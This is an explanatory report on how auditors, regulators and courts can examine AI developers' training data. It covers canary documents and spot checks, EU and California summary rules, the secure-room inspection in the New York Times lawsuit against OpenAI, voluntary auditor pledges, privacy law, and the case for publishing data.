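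The auditor could place documents containing invented facts on ordinary websites without telling the developer. If the model knew those facts but the committed dataset didn't contain the documents, that would suggest the developer had trained on a source it didn't disclose. This is one of the few ways to catch an undisclosed source without repeating the training. It works only for sources where the auditor planted documents, and one web page may leave no detectable trace in a large model. A developer that recognized the planted documents could also give honest attributions for queries about them and falsify the rest.

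Spot checks are simpler. The developer commits to its documents, their scores and any redacted versions. The auditor then picks documents at random, reads the originals under a confidentiality agreement and recomputes their scores. By the same formula as for retraining random segments, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record if the developer altered 1% of the records, but only a 53% chance if it altered 250 out of 100,000. The auditor should therefore check some of the top-ranked documents as well as a random sample of the rest, where a developer would put anything it wanted to hide. Showing the auditor 300 people's records is a real loss of privacy, but a far smaller one than opening the whole dataset. Spot checks can't find a document that the developer never committed to.

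An auditor can have a second party run the same attribution method, with the same settings, on a sample of the same committed documents. Small differences between the two rankings would be normal, but a publisher's articles should not drop from the top of one to the bottom of the other. The method has to be the same because different methods, such as a gradient method and an embedding search, often disagree even when both are run honestly, so comparing them would tell the auditor almost nothing about the developer's honesty.

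## What access do auditors, regulators and courts get today?

As of late 2026, the public gets summaries of training data, the EU's regulator can demand documents and answers, and newspapers suing OpenAI have won the right to search the training data itself in a locked room. Auditors invited by a developer mostly get to test the model.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU and California summaries | Everyone sees a description of the data | Little detail, and nothing about the model's behavior |
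| EU information requests | The European Commission sees documents and written answers | The Commission has to know what to ask |
| Court inspection | The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts see the data | Only for the lawsuit, with almost no copying |
| Agreement with the developer | A chosen auditor sees whatever the developer offers | The developer can refuse |
| Open publication | Everyone sees the data | Few developers do it |

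### What the public gets

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the form covers the kinds of data, the size of the datasets, and the public and private collections the developer used. For text scraped from the web, the developer must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of data collected.

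The form covers every stage of training, but not in much detail. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own version of the form, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that developers can give broad ranges instead of exact sizes. One range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer could tick the same box for Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data and for a dataset one-thousandth that size.

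The vagueness is partly deliberate. *Recital 107*, a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

A newspaper with a large website can probably learn from the list of domains whether the developer scraped it, but a small local paper outside the top 10% can't, nor can a novelist whose book was on somebody else's website. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will check that developers have filled in the form correctly. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the office won't check whether a developer used a particular work, so rights holders still have to prove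 that in court. An auditor who wants to know why a chatbot misbehaves can at most use the summary to decide where to look.

Many developers were slow to publish even this much. Earlier in 2026, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries that followed the template. On August 2, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rule. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. Many of the summaries were new, so the threat of enforcement seems to have helped.

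California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the summary must include the sources and types of data, whether the data contains intellectual property or personal information, how the developer processed it, and any use of synthetic data. Hattingh, a commentator at the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published summaries.

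xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued instead. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law forces companies to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026, a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court accepted xAI's right to sue but found its trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected a ruling later in the year.

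xAI's worry isn't absurd, but AB 2013 asks for much less than a list of suppliers and their shares. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face", and two of xAI's main competitors evidently found a way to comply without giving up anything they considered vital. The same fact might also disappoint supporters of the law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that policymakers want these summaries to work like nutrition labels. A list of ingredients is useful to someone with an allergy, but it won't help a doctor work out which ingredient made a patient ill.

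### What the EU regulator can ask for

The European Commission, through its AI Office, can get more information than the public can. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation covers where developers got their data and how they filtered it. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, and it can use independent experts to help. Article 92 mentions access to the model and its source code but not to the training data. Article 91 seems broad enough to cover a request for a sample of the data, though a developer would probably contest it.

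According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent the first requests on August 24, 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft, how they monitor their use, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission wrote to developers that hadn't published the training data form or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright.

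A developer that ignores a first request gets a second one and then risks a fine. Fines for breaking the rules themselves can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Written answers work well for questions about sources and procedures. If the Commission asks whether a developer licensed a publisher's archive, the developer knows the answer and takes a serious risk by lying. Written answers are less useful for explaining a model's behavior, because the developer may not know the cause. OpenAI, for instance, unknowingly trained ChatGPT to mention goblins, so it could in good faith have denied doing so.

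The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who helped download an undisclosed data source could report it there, which is useful because cryptographic checks have great difficulty detecting when a developer adds such a source.

### Searching OpenAI's data in a lawsuit

The closest thing to full data access that outsiders have obtained from a leading developer came from a copyright case. The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and in October 2024 both sides agreed on rules for inspecting OpenAI's training data. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024) sets them out:

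1. The newspapers give five days' notice, and name each new person who will see the data at least five business days ahead.
2. Everyone signs a confidentiality agreement and shows photo identification.
3. They work in a secure room at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, or another place OpenAI chooses, on a laptop connected to the computer that holds the data.
4. They may not bring phones, cameras or storage devices into the room.
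5. They may take notes on a separate computer but may not copy training data into them.
6. OpenAI may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.

The data is for "attorneys' eyes only", so the lawyers and approved experts can read it but the newspapers' journalists generally can't. If the lawyers need a passage for a court filing, they save it in a special folder with its file name and location. OpenAI then has seven business days to hand over the passage or object. If it objects, the two sides have three business days to discuss the objection before the newspapers can go to the judge.

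Under these rules, OpenAI must provide tools for viewing and searching the data, and it may not unreasonably refuse a request to install the newspapers' own software. If given notice, it must also make a reasonable effort to keep the data available around the clock for several days so that long searches can finish. The newspapers can write down statistics such as the number of matches. They can also read a document, notice something odd and search for it straight away, unlike an evaluator who submits code for approval and gets back a summary.

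The newspapers can therefore find out whether OpenAI used their articles, and roughly how many. They might also notice if the data contained a garbled or poisoned batch. But the order covers only the data, not access to the model's parameters or the computing power needed to calculate gradients. Without those, the newspapers can show that an article was in the training data but not how much it influenced ChatGPT's answers. They also can't retrain a model without the articles, since the data isn't allowed to leave the room.

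The order requires no cryptographic commitments. OpenAI must provide the data as kept in the ordinary course of business, and the main deterrent to preparing a cleaner copy is the penalty a court could impose if it were discovered. The newspapers may also request data that comes to light later.

In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent over 150 hours on the searches, and that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folder structure, so the lawyers said they had to redo the work. They didn't accuse OpenAI of erasing the files on purpose. OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested, and said it believed no files had been lost. An auditor who works on the developer's machine should probably get a separate, protected copy of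 their own results.

The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) for Microsoft in the same litigation sets similar rules, providing a secured laptop and search tools in a secure room. But this kind of access requires a lawsuit, and what the lawyers learn stays mostly confidential unless it reaches a public filing or a trial.

### What invited auditors get

Auditors who work by agreement with a developer depend on what it is willing to share. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI let it see the model's reasoning, which ordinary users don't see in full, and answered questions about the model and its training. Because some of this information was sensitive, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR published it. METR didn't report receiving any training data.

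The outside evaluators who tested Gemini in an enclave didn't either, nor did the outside team in Anthropic's auditing game. The demonstration by EleutherAI and OpenMined did involve hidden training data, but a nonprofit had assembled it largely from public sources. The demonstration showed that the procedure works, but didn't show whether a commercial developer would accept it.

More outside auditors are on the way. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes what the companies agreed to set up:

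- internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this

In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

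Neither the published commitments nor the December dates cover training data. Auditors check whether the controls work, mostly by testing the model and reading the developer's logs, and they could do this well without learning why a model misbehaves. They have a reason to examine the training data only if a company counts filtering it as a control, for instance to remove instructions for making chemical weapons, because they can hardly judge whether the filter works without searching what it let through. The standards due in January could make this explicit, but the companies are writing them.

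Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, so the company has promised to let in an independent auditor. It is also arguing in court that publishing even a summary of its data would destroy its trade secrets. These positions are compatible because an auditor can examine the data without making it public.

### The arguments over secrecy

OpenAI resisted handing over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the newspapers on the grounds of its users' privacy. The OpenAI (2025) filing cites a well-known law article on the "surprising failure of anonymization". The conversations were records of ChatGPT's use, not training data, but the argument would apply equally to conversations that a developer trains on. The court wasn't persuaded that privacy should rule out such disclosure altogether. In March 2026 it ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins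 Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Developers also worry about competition, security and lawsuits. EleutherAI and OpenMined accept that wider access could expose trade secrets or make an AI system less secure, and they designed their procedure to reduce those risks. The Law Society of Ireland notes that the EU's public summaries could create legal trouble for developers in other countries. Even a developer that did nothing wrong may have to defend itself in court.

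Supporters of disclosure respond that secrecy also protects developers who have done wrong. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California's law, argues that large technology companies control access to information about how their systems work and affect public debate. Copyright holders object more specifically that they have to prove a developer used their work, while the developer holds nearly all the evidence. If developers refuse to discuss their data, outsiders can't tell one that copied pirated books from one that licensed everything.

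Most of the developers' arguments are much stronger against publishing the data than against confidential inspection. If OpenAI can let its opponents' lawyers search its training data without the data becoming public, it could let a safety auditor search it on the same terms. Fear of lawsuits is the exception, because a court could later force even a confidential auditor to disclose anything they find. A developer might reasonably ask for legal protection against this before agreeing to an audit, although copyright holders would have good reason to object.

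A June 2024 forecast predicted some of this. It held that AI companies would have good reasons to develop attribution for their own use, but that most would prefer to keep it private. Some might offer it as a feature. According to the same forecast, governments were very unlikely to require public access to training data or to attribution tools, and accurate attribution for frontier models was probably two to five years away.

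Two and a half years later, the forecast has held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic have internally traced strange model behavior to training data and published some of their conclusions. OLMoTrace does show users the training text, but it comes from a nonprofit that had already published its data. The EU and California require only summaries of training data. The methods have turned out to be less secret than the data, however. Anyone can download the attribution library Bergson, but they can't use it to explain ChatGPT without ChatGPT's parameters and training data.

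### When the data is about people

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consulting personal data counts as processing it, so an auditor who reads a training document about an identifiable person needs a legal basis, even if they copy nothing and have signed a confidentiality agreement. A regulator can usually rely on its legal powers. A private auditor would probably have to rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that the audit has a proper purpose, that it requires reading the data, and that the interests of the people in the data don't outweigh that purpose.

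Medical records and other sensitive data, including data about religion or sexual orientation, need a further justification, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the use for reasons of substantial public interest. Asking millions of people for consent is impractical, and many can't be traced. A law that gave accredited auditors a clear right to read such data, under strict conditions, would solve much of the problem.

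The GDPR also requires people to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose. An auditor who can answer a question with a count shouldn't read the files. This favors starting with totals or masked examples and opening only the few originals that still matter. Similarly, the newspapers in New York can freely record the number of matches but have to justify each passage they take away.

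Masking may also help legally. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court held in 2025 that data with the identifying details replaced isn't always personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of working out whom it describes. But an auditor of AI models will usually have a language model and a web connection, which is all Wen and Li's attackers needed to identify many of the people in the masked interviews. Working in a room without internet access would make it easier to argue that the auditor can't identify anyone.

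Data protection law doesn't forbid audits, but it gives a developer that doesn't want one a respectable reason to refuse. An auditor who has planned for these rules will be harder to turn away.

### Publishing the data

Ai2 publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so nobody has to apply for it, sue for it or rely on a developer's summary of it. Anyone who doubts Goodfire's conclusions about the preference pairs can read the same pairs, and several auditors can study the same question with different methods and compare their results.

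Governments could encourage developers to publish their training data, for instance by making this a condition of public funding or computing time. Requiring it of every developer would be far more drastic. A developer that licensed a news archive usually can't republish it, and publishing private conversations would harm the people in them. If someone later finds a medical file or a dangerous recipe in the data, the developer can delete its own copy but not everyone else's. A general requirement would therefore push developers toward data they are free to share, which might make their models worse.

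A narrower rule could cover only the later training stages, which use much less data and where Goodfire found the mislabeled pairs. Developers would probably resist this even more than publishing a list of websites, because much of the difference between chatbots comes from these stages. They might accept a rule that lets auditors read this data in a secure room and gives the public only a description.

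Research on open models can show that an attribution method works, or that a certain kind of labeling mistake makes a model comply with harmful requests, but it can't show whether a particular commercial developer made that mistake when training a closed model.
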